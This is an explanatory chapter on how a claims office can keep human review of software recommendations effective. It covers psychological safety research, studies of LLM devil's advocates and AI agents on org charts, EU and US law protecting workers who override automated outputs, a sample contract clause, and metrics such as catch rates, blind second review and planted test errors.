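Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard Business School, did much of the work that made psychological safety a common idea in management. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing units, she found that units with better leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors. Her explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to report their mistakes. The study covered only eight units, but it's a useful warning for a claims office, which can't tell from the count alone whether a team that reports twice as many mistakes as another is worse at its job or more honest.

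Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that people on teams with more psychological safety asked for feedback and discussed errors more often, and that these teams also performed better. This is a correlation, and good performance could instead increase psychological safety, since people on a successful team have less to fear from admitting a mistake.

In a 2006 study of 23 newborn intensive care units, Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson found that staff felt safer where leaders invited and appreciated their contributions. Status also made less difference to how safe people felt in those units. These are again correlations, so the leaders' behavior may not have caused the differences.

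Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant (2022) ran a field experiment, which provides stronger evidence. They randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for criticism and others to tell their teams about criticism they had already received. A year later, psychological safety was higher in the teams whose leaders had shared criticism, but asking for it made no lasting difference. In follow-up interviews, the researchers traced the lack of a lasting effect to leaders who became defensive or did not act on the criticism.

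The result suggests that telling staff they can raise concerns does little if nothing happens when they do. A head of claims could begin a meeting by describing a refusal she approved last month without opening the surveyor's letter, and what a colleague told her about it. When an officer then challenges a recommendation, a short reply is useful, such as "Thank you. Which document shows it? You'll have an answer by Thursday." If no answer comes by Thursday, the officer will remember that better than the thanks. None of these studies involved recommendations from software, so applying the findings to them rests on an assumption, though a plausible one.

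### Asking someone to disagree

Some teams assign someone, traditionally called a devil's advocate, to make an objection instead of waiting for a real one. In the claims office, a different officer could take the role each week and argue against a few recommendations that her colleagues accepted. Rotating the role prevents anyone from getting a permanent reputation for being difficult.

An AI system can also play the part. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 138 groups of three people, who had to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew. (The six officers who had each seen one missed renewal were in much the same position.)

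In two thirds of the groups, a language model followed the conversation. It summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute, and suggested an alternative when the group seemed to agree too quickly. It wasn't told which candidate was best. It wrote to each person privately in some groups and to everyone in others. With each version, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without the model.

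That is a large improvement, but it may owe little to the devil's advocate, because the researchers didn't test the model's three activities separately. A group also counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the model made groups much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the gain may therefore come from groups in which two members were already right and the third came to agree. The members were also strangers with equal status, so nobody had to contradict a boss.

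In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors and the junior had reasons to prefer different options, and the seniors decided together whether the junior would get a bonus. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI wrote its own counterarguments. In the others, the junior could also privately send the AI an objection, which it rephrased and posted as its own.

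| Juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also passed on the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors liked having an AI that argued with the seniors, though it didn't make them feel safer. When the AI passed on the juniors' own objections, they felt less safe than with no AI. The interviews suggest this was because they watched the group ignore their ideas. One senior said of the AI's messages, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

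These averages are uncertain because each of the two AI versions had only about 12 juniors. The tasks also had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups decided better. But it's the closest evidence here on how an unanswered challenge affects the person who made it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a position paper, concludes that anonymity isn't enough and that a group also has to hear, attribute and acknowledge dissent. For the claims office, this means that an anonymous channel is useful for someone who fears her manager, but her report still needs a public answer.

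The seniors' reaction also illustrates the main objection to staged dissent, which is that people discount an argument when they know nobody believes it. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that human devil's advocates often lack a real objection and risk being shunned when they challenge powerful colleagues. In experiments the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001, people who really disagreed prompted better thinking in a group than people who were playing the part. Even the people staged dissent is meant to help may doubt its value. A junior interviewed for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, it was better to save energy and decide without AI.

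The claims office can make its weekly critic harder to dismiss by having her choose files she really doubts and bring a document for each, such as a bank receipt. Her colleagues may discount an opinion she holds only because it's her turn, but they can't discount a document for that reason.

### Giving the software a job title

How an office talks about its software may also affect who feels responsible for checking it. Some companies now give AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own) a name and a place on the organisational chart. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 finance and human resources managers, and 23% said their company did this.

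Their experiment has a conflict of interest. Three of the four authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on adopting AI. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues say in a piece for the institute that the challenge is how to adopt AI agents, not whether to. BCG stands to benefit commercially from a finding that companies need help to do it properly. The paper is also marked as preliminary.

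The researchers analysed results from 813 managers, who had 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. Managers in the same field got the same documents. Some read that an AI tool had drafted the documents, some that the author was "ALEX-3", an AI employee on their team, and some that it was a human employee called Alex.

Across all managers, these descriptions made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes. The effects appeared only among managers whose companies already had AI agents on the organisational chart:

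| Managers with AI agents on their company's chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for an extra review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | 27% |

If about 23% of the 813 managers were in this subgroup, only about 60 managers in it read each description. The evidence that managers gave themselves less responsibility is also weak by the usual standard. The researchers checked company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI, and none of these explained the pattern.

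Summaries of the study have often left out the subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors in a study of more than 1,200 managers, but the study's own estimates give that figure only for the subgroup. Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) also describes the effects as if they applied to everyone. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* correctly distinguishes the subgroup from the full sample.

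Rogelberg quotes one of the BCG authors, who calls the extra requests for review "passing the buck". That may be unfair to the managers. The experiment rewarded them for asking when they had missed more than half of the errors. Those in the subgroup who read about an AI employee checked less well, but their decisions about whether to ask were right about 17 percentage points more often. The extra requests do mean more files for the second reviewer.

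The shift in responsibility matters more for the return path. Krass mentions a company where people respond to errors by asking why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake. If the claims officer reports missed renewals and is told "Kevin got it wrong", nobody has agreed to repair the payment list. Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing every AI agent with a person responsible for its work. The reply to the claims officer should name that person and give the date by which the software will read the bank's new list.

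## What law and employment contracts protect

The claims office has promised not to penalise honest overrides, but a new head of claims could drop that promise. Suppose he gives the officer who paid the kitchen fire claim a written warning for overriding the software. How far the law can help her depends on a distinction that people often miss.

The officer's employer may have a duty to make human oversight workable, for example by training officers and giving them time to read the files. The family with the burnt kitchen may have a right to an explanation of a refusal, or to have someone review it. The officer may be protected from punishment for contesting the recommendation, and only that protection would get her warning withdrawn.

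Most law on automated decisions sets out employers' duties and the rights of affected people. EU data protection law, for example, lets people contest certain important decisions that a computer makes alone, and have a human review them. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) describes a California law that requires state-regulated health plans and disability insurers to have a licensed professional, not software, decide whether care is medically necessary. The duty falls on the insurer, and the law leaves open what happens to a doctor whose manager thinks she disagrees with the software too often.

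### A law that protects the reviewer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, has all three elements. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery services. For example, such a company's software might suspend a courier's account for suspected fraud.

The company must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee and override decisions like this. The courier can demand written reasons and ask for a review. If the suspension infringed his rights, the company must correct it within two weeks or, if that isn't possible, compensate him, as Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) explains. The employee who restores his account against the software's advice has "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse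 treatment".

The claims officer needs that protection but doesn't have it, because the directive covers only people whom a platform assigns to oversee the systems that manage its workers. The directive also binds governments rather than companies. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and its value to a reviewer will depend on what she has to prove under that law and what a court can award her.

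### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is much broader, but it has no such sentence about the reviewer. Its main oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits.

Article 14 requires the supplier to build the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, a requirement that Fischer and colleagues quote. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

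These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set fixed start dates, replacing an earlier proposal to tie the start to the readiness of technical standards. Provimedia's *AI Literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act* (2026) gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as some medical devices.

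Even then, the claims office will probably fall outside them. The list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not the handling of household claims. A wrongly refused claim can therefore leave a family without heating, even though the law doesn't classify the software that refused it as high-risk.

The AI literacy duty does cover the claims office, because it applies to AI systems at every level of risk, but the Omnibus weakened it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the old and current texts side by side. Employers used to have to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

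According to the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. A&O Shearman describes the new version as an obligation of means, so an employer still has to make an effort but doesn't have to achieve a result. The two-hour session with old claims would surely meet this duty. A short text about how chatbots work might also meet it, although such a text made the Estonian pupils reject more good advice without clearly helping them spot bad advice.

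### What "authority" is worth

Suppose the claims software did count as high-risk and Article 26 already applied. The officer had the authority to override, since the software let her enter a different amount and her job description allowed it, but she got a warning for using that authority.

Her employer has complied on a formal reading of "authority", because nothing prevented the override, but not on a practical one, because an officer who expects a warning each time can't realistically use the power. The practical reading seems to me to fit better with an article meant to produce working oversight, but the wording of the Platform Work Directive counts against it. The EU adopted that directive four months after the AI Act, with almost the same words about competence, training and authority, and added a separate sentence about dismissal and discipline. That sentence would be unnecessary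 if "authority" already included protection from punishment. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes the similar wording and says the directive goes further than the AI Act in several respects.

Even if a court accepted the practical reading, the Act would help the officer only indirectly. Article 26 places the duty on her employer, and a regulator enforces it with fines. The Act doesn't give her a claim to compensation or to have the warning withdrawn. She could cite the breach in a case under national employment law, and the argument might be a good one, but no court can test it until the duty applies.

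She would also have to show that her override was reasonable. Authority to override can't require an employer to tolerate an officer who rejects every tenth file without opening it.

Article 2(11) of the Act lets member states keep or introduce laws on AI at work that protect workers better than the Act does, and allow collective agreements that do the same.

### Reporting a breach and disagreeing with an output

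Whistleblower law protects employees directly. Under the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, employers may not retaliate against someone who reports a breach of EU law in one of the listed areas, which include financial services, product safety and consumer protection. That person needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but doesn't have to be right. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel and tell the person within three months what they are doing about the report. Since August 2026, the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

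The United States has no single equivalent. Many federal and state laws each protect certain kinds of reports, and California's is one of the broader ones. According to CalCPA's *Don't Labor Under New Laws* (2024), an employee in California needs reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of the law. If her employer disciplines her within 90 days of her report, the law presumes retaliation. This presumption gives her limited help, because the employer only has to offer a legitimate reason, and then she has to prove her case.

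If the claims officer thinks a burst pipe is worth €900 and the software proposes €400, nobody has broken a law. Either she or the software has made an ordinary mistake, and working out which is part of everyone's job. Whistleblower law is designed for cases such as an officer reporting that the head of claims learned that 75 families received wrong refusals and decided not to tell them because paying would be expensive. That officer may well be reporting a breach of consumer or insurance law.

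There are sensible reasons not to treat every disagreement about an amount as whistleblowing. Employers could hardly manage anyone if it were, and courts would have to decide how much a burst pipe claim is worth. Whistleblower law is also meant to bring hidden wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, and an override is usually on the record already. But this limit excludes nearly all the challenges an organisation relies on to catch its software's mistakes. The officer seldom has grounds to believe from a single case that anyone broke a law. Those grounds appear, if at all, when somebody has collected many cases and managers have declined to act on them.

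In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A Los Angeles prosecutor had reviewed a police affidavit, concluded that it contained serious misstatements, and recommended dropping the case. His supervisors went ahead, and he claimed that they later punished him. His recommendation wasn't protected because making it was part of his job. The ruling doesn't limit whistleblower statutes, but a reviewer in a government benefits office who objects to a recommendation is in much the same position.

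Health care has some wider rules. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) describes a Californian law that bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. The law covers complaints made to the facility itself and complaints about poor care that isn't illegal. It presumes retaliation if the facility acts against someone within 120 days of her complaint and the responsible staff knew about the complaint.

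A Californian nurse in Ms. Beebe's position would therefore have good protection if she complained that the sepsis algorithm ignores leukaemia. It is much less clear that the rule would protect her if she declined to draw the blood, because she would be acting on her objection rather than complaining, and the hospital could say it was disciplining her for breaking the protocol.

### Staff of AI companies

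California also has a whistleblower law, in force since 1 January 2026, for employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It protects staff who work on the risk of serious safety incidents when they report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law also protects these staff when they report that the company has broken the same law. The largest developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which most claims officers cannot expect from their employers.

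The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill from May 2025, would protect AI company employees who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses or a failure to respond to a serious public danger. In Europe, the extension of the whistleblower directive to the AI Act also covers developers' employees.

These rules have the same gap, though they cover more serious dangers. A tester would have a strong claim to protection if she believed her company was concealing a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, but probably none if she thought an automated safety check had wrongly cleared one answer, even though the company needs to hear about both.

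### Laws and bills on clinical judgement

The most direct attempts to protect overrides come from American health care, and most have failed. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes what happened to three California bills in September 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) is a federal proposal.

| Measure | Main rule | Kind of rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
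| AB 1979, California | Health facilities must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement when AI informs care | Duty on the employer | Signed, applies from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 947, California | Employers can't discipline or dismiss someone on software output alone | Right of the person affected | Signed, applies from 1 July 2027 |
| AB 2575, California | Employers may not retaliate against a health worker for following or rejecting AI output | Protection for the reviewer | Vetoed 30 September 2026 |
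| Right to Override Act, US | Employers may not punish a health professional for an override | Protection for the reviewer | Introduced 9 October 2025, not passed |

The two bills that would have protected the reviewer have not become law, but the two that impose a duty or help the person affected have.

KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) said before the signing that AB 1979 would give a doctor or nurse the final say, but that person need not be the nurse at the bedside. The charge nurse who overruled Adam Hart was also a licensed professional, so a hospital could satisfy a law like AB 1979 in such a case if she had used her own judgement instead of just following the alert. Professional licensing boards enforce the law, and they can't give a nurse her job back.

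SB 947 protects employees when software assesses *them*. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. If a program rated a claims officer as a poor performer because she overrode automated recommendations too often, her manager would need other evidence, such as her files, before disciplining her. But a manager who dislikes overrides could still discipline her on his own judgement.

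### Why the override bill failed

AB 2575 would have let a health worker complain to California's labour commissioner if her employer punished her for rejecting an AI system's output or relying on it. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), an early version declared that workers shouldn't be penalised for relying in good faith on technology their employer had approved. Protecting both choices is sensible, because a rule that protected only workers who rejected the output would give staff a reason to reject it when in doubt.

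The bill would also have prevented a company that made or used the system from escaping liability by arguing that a professional's failure to override it caused the harm. Without such a rule, a vendor can try to argue that a nurse was there to catch the system's mistakes, even if her hospital made that difficult.

In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, National Nurses United presents AB 2575 as a defence of nurses who catch errors before they reach patients. The California Hospital Association, opposing the bill, objects in *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* that a hospital couldn't have taken action against a worker even when a patient was harmed.

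That objection is partly right, because a nurse who dismisses a correct sepsis alert without looking at the patient should answer for it. But if protection ends whenever a patient comes to harm, she loses it when she needs it, and she will take that into account before she overrides any alert. Protection should depend on whether she examined the patient and had a reason for her decision.

Governor Gavin Newsom gave two other reasons for his veto, according to Holland & Knight. He considered the bill's "solely based on" standard of proof impractical, and he said the labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both reasons are fair. Employers rarely punish someone for only one reason, so a nurse who had also been late twice might never be able to prove her case. Judging whether an override was reasonable also requires some medical knowledge, for example about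 sepsis.

LegiScan's *CA AB858* records that Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on health technology, clinical guidelines and workers' rights in September 2022. The bill would have added the same article to the state's Labor Code. The Assembly had passed it by 58 votes to 16, so the idea has enough support in the legislature to return.

### The federal bill

The Right to Override Act is more detailed. Senator Ed Markey, who introduced it, told a hearing about nurses who need a supervisor "three floors away" to approve an override, MeriTalk reported. His bill would let professionals override promptly whenever they judged it right for the patient. The punishments it forbids include a worse schedule, a bad appraisal, and the loss of training or remote work, which matters because few managers would openly dismiss someone for an override. Fines could reach $76,987 for a violation and ten times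 that for repeated ones.

The bill also covers professionals who decide for a health plan whether to pay for care. If a plan expected them to stay within 1% of the software's estimate, as STAT reported of naviHealth, they could depart further from the estimate and challenge any penalty for doing so.

One provision of the bill would require employers to prohibit sharing data on how often an identifiable professional overrides the system. This would make agreement targets harder to enforce, but it could also stop a hospital from noticing a doctor whose overrides are nearly always wrong. The bill does allow employers to review how well the system performs. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

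### What a contract can add

An employer and its staff can agree on protections without new legislation. Many American union contracts allow discipline only for "just cause", and a nurse who thinks her employer had none can take the dispute to an independent arbitrator. Arbitrators commonly consider whether the rule was reasonable, whether she knew about it, whether the employer investigated fairly, and whether it treats others the same way. A nurse disciplined for a careful override of an automated recommendation could make arguments on each of these points.

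But arbitrators generally expect employees to obey an instruction first and file a grievance afterwards, unless obeying would be illegal or dangerous. If that exception didn't clearly cover danger to a patient, Hart would have had to start the fluids and complain later. A union therefore needs a just-cause clause that specifically covers overrides, not just a general one. KALW reports that members of the California Nurses Association picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI in September 2026.

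Where workers have no union, the protection should go into their employment contracts. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, and their staff handbooks often state that nothing in them is binding. In much of Europe, an employer needs a valid reason to dismiss someone, but a written clause still helps to settle in advance that an honest override is not a valid reason.

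The clause below is for the claims office. It uses the good-faith test for overrides and avoids the weaknesses of AB 2575. The officer doesn't have to prove that her override was the only reason for a punishment, and people who understand claims settle any dispute. The clause protects her even if a loss follows, but not if she never looked at the evidence. A hospital's version would have to let a nurse record her reason as soon as an emergency allowed. A lawyer should check the wording against local law.

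> You may reject a recommendation from our software, send it to a second reviewer, or stop the software under our stop procedure. This clause protects you if you honestly believed something was wrong and recorded a reason from the case before you knew the result. We will not dismiss, discipline or demote you for a protected challenge, reduce your pay, mark down your appraisal, or give you worse hours or duties, even if you were mistaken and your decision caused a loss. If we do any of these things within 90 days of your challenge, we must show that we would have done so without it. You are not protected if you invented your reason, ignored the documents it depends on, acted for your own benefit or a friend's, or exceeded your payment limit, or if you went against a second reviewer's final decision, unless following that decision would have broken the law or put someone in serious danger.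 We may still correct your decision, train you or ask a colleague to check your work, just as we would if you had wrongly accepted a recommendation. Three people with experience of claims will decide any disagreement between us about this clause. You choose one, we choose one, and those two choose the third. None of them may be your manager. This clause does not limit your legal right to report wrongdoing.

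## Measuring whether people catch errors

An employer can adopt a clause like that, train its officers and redesign their screens, and still not know whether the officers catch more of the software's errors. The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that people depart from, but by itself it is weak evidence of how well they catch errors.

### Two teams with the same override rate

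Suppose two teams each handle 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each team overrides 80. Team A is right in 40 of its overrides and team B in 10.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 40 of 950 (4.2%) | 70 of 950 (7.4%) |

The last two rows give the numbers an office needs:

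catch rate = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

false rejection rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

A low catch rate means overreliance, and a high false rejection rate means underreliance. If catching an error saves the firm 10 and a wrong override costs it 4, as in the earlier example, team A's overrides gain the firm 240. Team B's lose it 180, so the firm would be better off if team B accepted every recommendation without reading it.

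As in the training session, the office should keep the two rates separate, because a single score can hide the difference between them. Team A makes the right call on 950 of its 1,000 files, but a team that accepted every recommendation without opening a file would do just as well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations improved a combined score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the improvement didn't come from catching more errors.

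Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, look at human oversight through signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell right from wrong recommendations from how much evidence she wants before she rejects one. The first is her sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Team A's sensitivity is about 2.6 and team B's is 0.6, compared with zero for someone who overrides at random.

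The distinction matters when an office judges a new prompt. If team A's officers became more suspicious without getting any better at telling good recommendations from bad, they could raise their catch rate to 90% and catch five more errors, but they would then reject about 94 right recommendations instead of 40. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that accuracy can also stay the same while people's threshold moves.

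Papers define a "hit" differently, so anyone comparing published figures should check the definition. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, counts a rejected error as a hit, while *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts an accepted piece of correct advice. *Beyond Accuracy* also counts "right-reason hits", where the overseer names the actual fault. The claims office can count these from its log. They matter because an officer who rejects a bad refusal because "the software is hopeless with leaks" may just have been lucky.

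Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used measures like the two rates above. Another ten used a pair of measures from 2023 that require the person to answer before she sees the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas, which in plain words are:

relative self-reliance = times she kept her right answer ÷ times she was right and the AI was wrong

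relative AI reliance = times she switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times she was wrong and the AI was right

Suppose team A's officers enter their own figure first. They are right on 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations and stick to their figure on 24 of those, so their relative self-reliance is 80%. Both measures leave out files where the officer and the software agreed from the start, because that agreement doesn't show that the officer relied on the software. This makes them good for studying how people use advice. But if an officer makes the same mistake as the software, the policyholder still gets a wrong refusal, and only the catch rate includes that file. An office should therefore start with the two simple rates.

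Experiments give little idea of how often to expect people to catch errors at work. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or online workers, and few studies tracked how people's reliance on AI changed over time.

### Finding out which recommendations were wrong

Both rates can be calculated only if someone knows which recommendations were wrong. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu note in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* that most research assumes this is known. The claims office often doesn't know it.

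One solution is a *blind second review*. The office takes its random sample of one file in 20, and another officer decides each claim from the beginning, without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar check on bullets and cartridge cases in Houston. The second examiner can't see the first one's notes or conclusions, and the two discuss their results only after a manager has recorded both.

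The second officer has to redo the work instead of reading through the first decision. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains why, using AI-drafted legal documents as its example. A reader can check the citations in a document but can't tell from the page that one is missing. Likewise, a refusal letter doesn't mention the bank receipt that the software overlooked.

The second officer can also be wrong. Officers working without the software get one claim in ten wrong, so in a month's sample of 1,000 files they would disagree with about 95 right recommendations and 45 wrong ones. If the office treated every disagreement as a software error, it would be wrong two times in three. A third person should settle disagreements from the documents, without knowing which answer came from the software. The office would still miss about five software errors, because the second officer made the same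 mistakes.

The review has to sample acceptances as well as overrides, because the errors that officers missed are all among the acceptances. Reviewing only the few overrides would show how often overrides are right, but not what officers missed. The sample also has to include files that no trigger selected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment errors in SNAP, the American food assistance programme, and compared checking only the cases that AI flagged with also reviewing unflagged ones. With the AI's detection rate set low, 17 jurisdictions reached the error target by checking only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by checking both kinds. Even when the AI found every error it was able to find, the figures were 21 and 27. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but in every version there were some types of error that the AI could not detect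 and only ordinary review could find.

The reviewers should also record how serious each error is, because a team could catch 80% of errors and miss the most expensive ones. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The claims office can record the cost of each error in euros and mark any error that leaves someone without heating.

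### Planting known errors

The second solution is to plant *seeded errors* among the ordinary files, so that the office knows the right answers in advance. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one option for testing reviewers.

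Airports have long tested whether baggage screeners catch threats. *Threat Image Projection*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes software that adds images of guns and explosives to X-rays of carry-on bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyzes almost 1.2 million of these tests at a European airport, where the software added a fake threat to 2.9% of images. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake item; otherwise, someone searches the bag.

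For the claims office, the procedure could be:

1. Someone outside the claims team takes an old file on which the software was wrong and changes the names, dates and amounts. The mix of errors should match what the blind reviews find.
2. That person attaches the file to a fictitious policy which the payment and letter systems can't process. The file disappears once the officer has decided, and someone checks before noon that no letter has gone out.
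3. Managers tell all staff that planted files exist and roughly how many there are, but not which ones they are.
4. The officer sees the result straight after her decision, with the document that shows the error.
5. The office uses the results to improve the workflow and never to discipline anyone. It reports them by type of error, not by officer.

The office should also plant some correct recommendations that look odd. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, so a screener who reported every bag would have had a perfect score.

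Making test cases realistic is the hardest part. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images. About a third looked wrong in some way, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners could learn to look for signs of a fake instead of for weapons. Houston's laboratory did better by copying the police's packaging, paperwork and case numbers. Its analysts recognised 51 of 901 completed test cases as tests.

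*Blind testing in firearms* warns that openly announced tests may overstate accuracy, because people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Telling officers that some files are planted carries less of this risk, provided they can't tell which ones. It may make them read every file more carefully, which the office would presumably welcome. Airports want this effect, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

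Suppose the office plants 40 errors in a month and officers catch 24. The measured catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 75%. If they catch 28 of 40 the next month, the rise to 70% could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 21 points. Halving the margin of error on a single month's rate would take four times as many planted errors.

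The claims office can learn almost nothing about individual officers from these results, because 40 errors a month among 20 officers is only two each. At the airport, screeners needed about 100 tests each before their scores were consistent enough for a rough first comparison. Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard when scores have consequences for the person, and reaching it took 214 tests on average. If officers vary about as much as screeners do, the office would need almost nine years to collect that many for each officer.

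Some airports nevertheless reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a minimum. Screeners do hundreds of tests in half a year, which makes it statistically possible to judge them individually. Rewarding or penalising claims officers for their scores would still give them a reason to warn each other about recognisable test cases.

The catch rate for planted errors can also differ from the rate for real ones. Screeners with better scores found more of the prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them, but they caught a larger share of the fake images than of the real items. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), the best AI reviewer found 71 of 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, but Litvak says it is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. The claims office can compare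 the two rates because its blind reviews give a catch rate for real errors. If officers catch 60% of planted errors and 35% of real ones, the planted ones are too easy to catch.

### Signs that people have gone quiet

A low catch rate can come from inattention or from fear of disagreeing. Some measures of how the office treats disagreement can help distinguish the two, though people can game all of them.

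| Measure | How someone could game it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Time from challenge to answer | Reply "we're looking into it" and close the case | Count only replies that decide the matter, and include challenges still waiting |
| Share of challenges answered | Talk officers out of raising difficult ones | Ask the officer whether the reply dealt with her question |
| Anonymous survey | Run it just after bonuses, or lean on a small team | Have an outsider run it on fixed dates, with no separate results for groups under eight |
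| Officers who never challenge | Change a few payments by €5 | Read some of the overrides, and never set a minimum number |

Including unanswered challenges makes a large difference to measured response times. If managers answer five challenges within a day and ignore another five, the average time to an answer is under a day because it counts only the five they answered.

Survey questions should ask what people did, because a statement like "I feel able to speak up" is easy to agree with. Two better questions are "In the past month, did you accept a recommendation you thought was wrong?" and "If so, what stopped you from challenging it?" If the catch rate is low and many officers answer yes to the first question, that suggests fear or inconvenience is the problem. If the catch rate is low and nearly everyone answers no, officers probably aren't noticing the errors, or they don't believe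 the survey is anonymous.

Even an officer who handles no flood claims sees about 20 wrong recommendations a month. If she caught half of them, she would override about ten, so a month with no overrides needs an explanation. She may be accepting files unread, or she may be on a temporary contract and worried that overriding will hurt her chances of renewal. The second explanation becomes more likely if most of the officers who never override are temporary staff. A manager should treat the lack of overrides as a reason to talk to her. If he demanded three overrides a month, he would be pressuring her to disagree with the system, just as an agreement target pressures officers to accept its recommendations.

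### Whether people can still do it unaided

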